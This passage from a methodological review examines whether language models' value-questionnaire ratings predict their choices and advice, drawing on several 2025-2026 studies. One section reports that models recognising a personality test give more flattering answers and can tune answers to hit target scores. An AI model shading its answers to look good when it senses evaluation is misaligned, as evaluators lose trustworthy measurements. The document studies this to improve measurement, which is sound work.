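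### People and models in the same scenarios

Huang, Qin and colleagues (2026), in *Knowing But Not Doing*, gave people and models both a questionnaire and a set of everyday choices. The researchers took 3,000 requests for advice about work, money, education, relationships and ethics from Reddit. For each request, GPT-4o and Qwen-2.5 each wrote ten possible actions, one for each of Schwartz's ten basic values. The researchers divided each request's twenty actions into five questions with four options each, which gave 15,000 questions in total.

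Ten models, including Gemini 2.5 Pro, Claude Sonnet 4 and DeepSeek-V3, answered the scenario questions and completed the 40-item PVQ. Of 55 participants born and living in the United States, 47 passed the attention checks. They completed the PVQ and then answered up to 110 of the scenario questions. The researchers centred the PVQ scores and calculated how often each respondent chose the actions written for each value.

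The two measures correlated at 0.41 for people and 0.32 for models, which Huang and colleagues call a gap between knowing and acting. These figures are not comparable with those in the previous section, because they are correlations across the ten values rather than across people. They measure whether higher-rated values were chosen more often, not whether people who rate security higher than others do also choose secure options more often. With only ten values, the figures are also very imprecise. If we treat the values as a random sample, the 95 per cent interval around 0.41 runs from −0.30 to 0.83, so the gap between the two figures is not evidence that people and models differ.

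The other correlations in the study suggest that the gap may have more to do with the two formats than with hypocrisy. The average PVQ scores of people and models correlated at 0.91, and their average choices at 0.99. People and models agreed closely in each format, but both showed only a weak link between their PVQ scores and their choices. An obvious reason is that the choices depend on how good the advice is. A respondent who values tradition may still reject the traditional answer to a question about student loans because it is poor advice.

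The models also made nearly identical choices, with correlations of 0.99 to 1.00 between every pair, compared with −0.79 to 0.98 between pairs of people. The study therefore can't show whether a model that rates a value higher than other models do also acts on it more.

### Rating, choosing and writing about the same situation

Questionnaires and scenarios differ in content as well as format. *STONIC* (Chetvergov, Ukolov and colleagues, 2026) removed the difference in content by using the same 5,144 situations in several formats. It tested 35 configurations, each a model with fixed settings. Twenty were tuned to follow instructions, and fifteen were base models, trained only to continue text. All had open weights and the largest had about 35 billion parameters, so the results don't cover the leading commercial models.

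Each configuration first rated possible responses to a situation one at a time, using the PVQ's six answer options. It then chose between pairs of responses, with each pair shown in both orders. Finally, it wrote its own answer with no options provided.

A model's ratings can differ greatly from its choices and from the answers it writes. For example, given a situation about a divorce, GLM-4.7 gave its highest rating to a response about personal growth and building a support network. When it had to choose between two responses at a time, it preferred a different response in all eight comparisons. When it wrote its own answer, it recommended a lawyer and a plan for regaining control.

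To measure how well ratings predicted choices, the researchers scored each choice 1 when the model chose the response it had rated higher, 0 when it chose the other, and 0.5 when the ratings were tied. Random choices would average 0.5. Ten configurations met all the conditions for reporting a link. Their scores ranged from 0.67 to 0.86 (Qwen3.6 27B), with a median of 0.73. Ties can make the link look weaker than it is. If 40 per cent of the pairs were tied, a score of 0.73 would mean the model chose the higher-rated response in 88 per cent of the remaining pairs.

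All 17 configurations with usable data had positive and statistically significant scores. Seven of them had incomplete data because they often failed to answer in the required format. The ten with complete data are often compared with the full 17, which wrongly suggests that the link was absent in the other seven. The remaining 18 configurations, mostly base models, gave too few valid answers to calculate a score.

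The researchers also tested whether each model's order of values stayed the same across formats. They used software that estimates which of Schwartz's ten values a text supports or opposes. The next table shows how closely the orders matched within each model.

| Formats compared | Configurations | Median rank correlation | Range |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ratings and choices | 17 | 0.73 | −0.38 to 0.95 |
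| Choices and free text | 23 | 0.50 | 0.13 to 0.70 |
| Ratings and free text | 18 | 0.44 | −0.48 to 0.66 |
| PVQ-40 and free text | 14 | 0.04 | −0.18 to 0.46 |

No configuration met the conditions for claiming that it has one profile across formats, mainly because the software found no value in almost half of the free answers. The researchers had required usable results for at least 80 per cent of the situations in each of their four collections, so they treat the question as unanswered. Ratings and choices are also more likely to match because both profiles are calculated from the same prewritten responses. If the software misreads a response, the error distorts both profiles in similar ways.

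In a last test, the models chose between their own earlier answer and the prewritten responses. All 17 configurations with sufficient data preferred their own. The median score was 0.79. A model would get this score if it chose its own answer in both orders 85 per cent of the time and the other response in both orders 6 per cent of the time. The preference could reflect strong consistency, or the models' own answers may have been longer or better suited to the situation. Offering each model an answer written by another model would help to separate these explanations.

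### The near-zero correlation

Didenko and colleagues correctly quote the figure in the last row of the table as 0.0367 and conclude that there is "virtually no empirical alignment" between questionnaire answers and free text. Chetvergov and colleagues, however, call the result expected, because the PVQ's portraits and the situations differ in content as well as format.

Some details support this more cautious reading. The table shows four of the ten values, averaged for each format over the configurations with data for that format.

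| Value | Rank in the PVQ-40 | Rank in free text | Found in free answers (%) | Average support when found (1 is full support) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Self-direction | 1 | 5 | 28 | 0.30 |
| Universalism | 2 | 9 | 5 | 0.96 |
| Conformity | 9 | 3 | 17 | 0.81 |
| Power | 10 | 10 | 7 | −0.03 |

Universalism ranks ninth in free text because it rarely came up. When it did, the models supported it more strongly than any other value. A person who cares deeply about the environment would also score low on universalism if most of the questions were about quarrels with flatmates.

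Subject matter doesn't explain everything. Self-direction was the models' top value in the questionnaire and the one that came up most often, but the models gave it only lukewarm support in free text. Each configuration also completed the PVQ only once, with one wording, and the earlier stability tests showed how misleading a single run can be. The near-zero correlation is a good reason not to predict a model's free text from one PVQ profile, but it is weak evidence that the two are unrelated.

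Didenko and colleagues also cite two studies that found somewhat stronger links. Shen and colleagues found correlations of about 0.1 to 0.3 between models' values and their ratings of related actions, though several were negative or could have been due to chance. Kovač and colleagues found correlations below 0.3 between values and behaviour in a donation task.

### Knowing the test, and wanting to look good

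A model may give a rating for reasons that have little to do with how it acts, such as having seen the questionnaire in training. In 2025, Jongwook Han and colleagues tested 21 models on four well-known questionnaires and found strong signs that the questionnaires were in the training data. For the PVQ-40 and a common personality test, the models could reproduce items and adjust their answers to reach a given score.

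A model that can reach a given score when asked to doesn't necessarily do so otherwise. A psychology student who knows the PVQ by heart can still answer it honestly. But contamination strengthens the earlier doubt about models whose ratings follow Schwartz's circle. Researchers can check for contamination by writing new items with the same meaning and comparing the answers. The VSM has been freely available for years, so item 1 needs the same check.

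Another reason is social desirability, the tendency to give answers that make you look good. In 2024, Aadesh Salecha and colleagues gave models a questionnaire on the Big Five personality traits, varying how many questions they asked at once. When there were more questions, the models could more easily recognize a personality test, and their answers became more flattering. GPT-4's scores moved by 1.2 standard deviations of human scores. Reversing the wording of the questions reduced the effect but didn't remove it, so a habit of agreeing can't fully explain it.

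Those models are old, and the effect may well differ in size in current ones. Which answer looks good is also less obvious on a value questionnaire. Rating kindness above power surely looks better than the reverse, but a high rating for personal time could look caring, while a moderate one could look hard-working. A researcher could test this by asking item 1 alone, and then as part of the full VSM with its title.

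In 2025, Sanne Peereboom and colleagues gave two personality questionnaires to three GPT models and found that the models' answers did not group the items the way people's answers do. They warned against chasing "cognitive phantoms", traits that exist only in the scoring instructions. The models in Rozen and colleagues' study also did not reproduce the circle of values when given plain instructions.

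This is a good reason not to assume that four answers from a model measure a trait, but it doesn't prove that the model has no steady inclinations. If a model always rates free evenings, free weekends and annual leave 5, its answers are completely consistent, but factor analysis would find no factor in them because they never vary.

### Choosing items by how people answer them

Value Portrait, a 2025 benchmark by another team led by Han, tries to replace the usual questionnaire items with more realistic ones. It has 104 situations, each with five possible responses. People rated how similar each response was to their own thoughts and also completed the PVQ. The researchers used a response to measure a value if people's ratings of that response correlated with their PVQ scores for the value.

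Researchers can link a response to a value by checking what the people who prefer it value, instead of relying on their own opinion of what it expresses. For example, suppose a colleague asks for help with a late project, and people who value security tend to prefer the response "Ask your manager first". That response then counts towards security even though it doesn't mention safety.

Age could confound this method. People who value security may prefer that response because they are older and have had more managers. The correlation would be real among people, but we could learn little from it about a model, which has no age. The method also validates ratings against other ratings, and neither set of ratings shows what people do.

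Chetvergov and colleagues included the Value Portrait situations in their study and compared the correlations from human respondents with their software's estimates of which values each response expresses. The median match was close to zero for all five versions of the software. Both could still be right, because the kind of people who like a piece of advice is a separate matter from the values it mentions. But a benchmark score for "security" can refer to either, so readers need to know which one is being reported.

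Ratings also predicted choices less well in these situations. The median score was 0.62, compared with 0.72 to 0.74 in the other three collections. The responses may have been closer in quality, which would produce more ties.

### What a rating could be measuring

Researchers interpret a model's ratings in at least three ways, which lead to different expectations about a model that gives personal time a 5.

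| The rating reflects | Meaning of the 5 | What we should then see |
|---|---|---|
| A disposition of the model | The model tends to favour free time in many tasks | The rating predicts its advice in new situations and survives changes of wording |
| A summary of its training text | The texts it learned from treat free time as important | Models trained on similar texts give similar ratings |
| A role set by the prompt | The character suggested by the prompt would answer 5 | Changing the role changes the ratings and other answers together |

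The link between ratings and choices in *STONIC* is consistent with a general disposition, but is only a modest test of one, because the models rated and chose between the same responses. A model that evaluates one piece of advice as sounder than another will rate it higher and choose it, even without a general value. A disposition should also carry over from a questionnaire to new situations, where the correlations have mostly been 0.3 or lower. These weak correlations can't rule out a disposition. Benevolence is also only weakly linked to kind behaviour in people, and that doesn't show that people have no values.

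The near-identical choices of American and Chinese models fit the idea that models summarize their training text, since all of them learned from large collections that probably overlap. Contamination could also explain the similarity. Huang and colleagues instead attribute it to the later training that was meant to make the models helpful and harmless. Comparing base models with their instruction-tuned versions could help test this explanation. In the thirteen such pairs that Chetvergov and colleagues studied, the two versions expressed nearly the same values in free text. The median difference was at most 0.025 for any value, on a measure where the average scores of the ten values ran from about 0 to 0.15. This suggests that later training changed little, but the evidence is weak because the software returned many blank results. The base models gave too few valid ratings to compare with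 those of the tuned versions.

The best evidence for the role interpretation comes from Yehudai, Rozen and Gera (2026), in *Teaching Values to Machines*. They told seven models to imagine being a person who greatly values one thing, such as power, and briefly described that value. The models then completed the PVQ-40 and five other questionnaires, which covered donations to charity, a game about sharing money, helpfulness, everyday activities and the Big Five personality traits.

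The researchers mixed the answers from different prompts into simulated populations and calculated how each value correlated with each behaviour. They then compared the pattern of correlations with the one found in studies of people. Each model's average match was between 0.46 and 0.68. The match was strongest for the charity game (0.78 on average) and the everyday activities (0.73), and weakest for helpfulness (0.39).

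These figures compare the pattern of the links between values and behaviour, not their strength. If three correlations were 0.3, 0.1 and −0.2 in people and 0.9, 0.3 and −0.6 in a model, the match would be a perfect 1, even though the model's behaviour tracked its values much more closely. The "behaviour" also consists of questionnaire answers about things a model can't do, such as celebrating a holiday.

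The results also do not show that a rating influences later answers, because the same prompt came before both questionnaires. In a more informative condition, the researchers replaced the instruction about values with a completed PVQ, which the models saw before the questions on behaviour. The average match fell from 0.59 to 0.42. For GPT-OSS-120B it stayed at about 0.68, but for Qwen3-235B it dropped from 0.56 to 0.17. Some models can therefore infer how a person would behave from that person's ratings, while others need to be told what the person values.

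Huang and colleagues found that four models could pick the action that reflected a given value 88.7 per cent of the time, but picked it less often when told to answer as someone who strongly holds that value. The largest drop was 6.6 per cent, for Gemini on achievement. The researchers call this "role-play resistance", but the models may have played the role sensibly, since someone who strongly holds a value doesn't always choose the action that best reflects it.

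The three interpretations can all be partly true. A model could learn from its training text how a helpful assistant talks about work and rest, and later training could make that assistant its usual role. If the model then kept to this role in most conversations, the role would be hard to distinguish from a disposition, and for many practical purposes people would not need to distinguish them.

The developer of the careers chatbot can find out what matters for her product without settling the question. She could write thirty system prompts that the chatbot might run under, from a recruiter's assistant to a wellbeing coach. Under each prompt, she would collect the chatbot's ratings for item 1 and its advice in fifty cases about overtime. People who haven't seen the ratings would then count how often the advice protects the user's evenings. If the ratings and counts correlate at 0.6 across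 the thirty prompts, the 95 per cent interval runs from about 0.3 to 0.8, and the rating is a useful quick check when she changes the prompt. With only ten prompts, the interval for the same correlation would include zero. If the rating changes from prompt to prompt while the advice stays the same, she should ignore the rating and test the advice.
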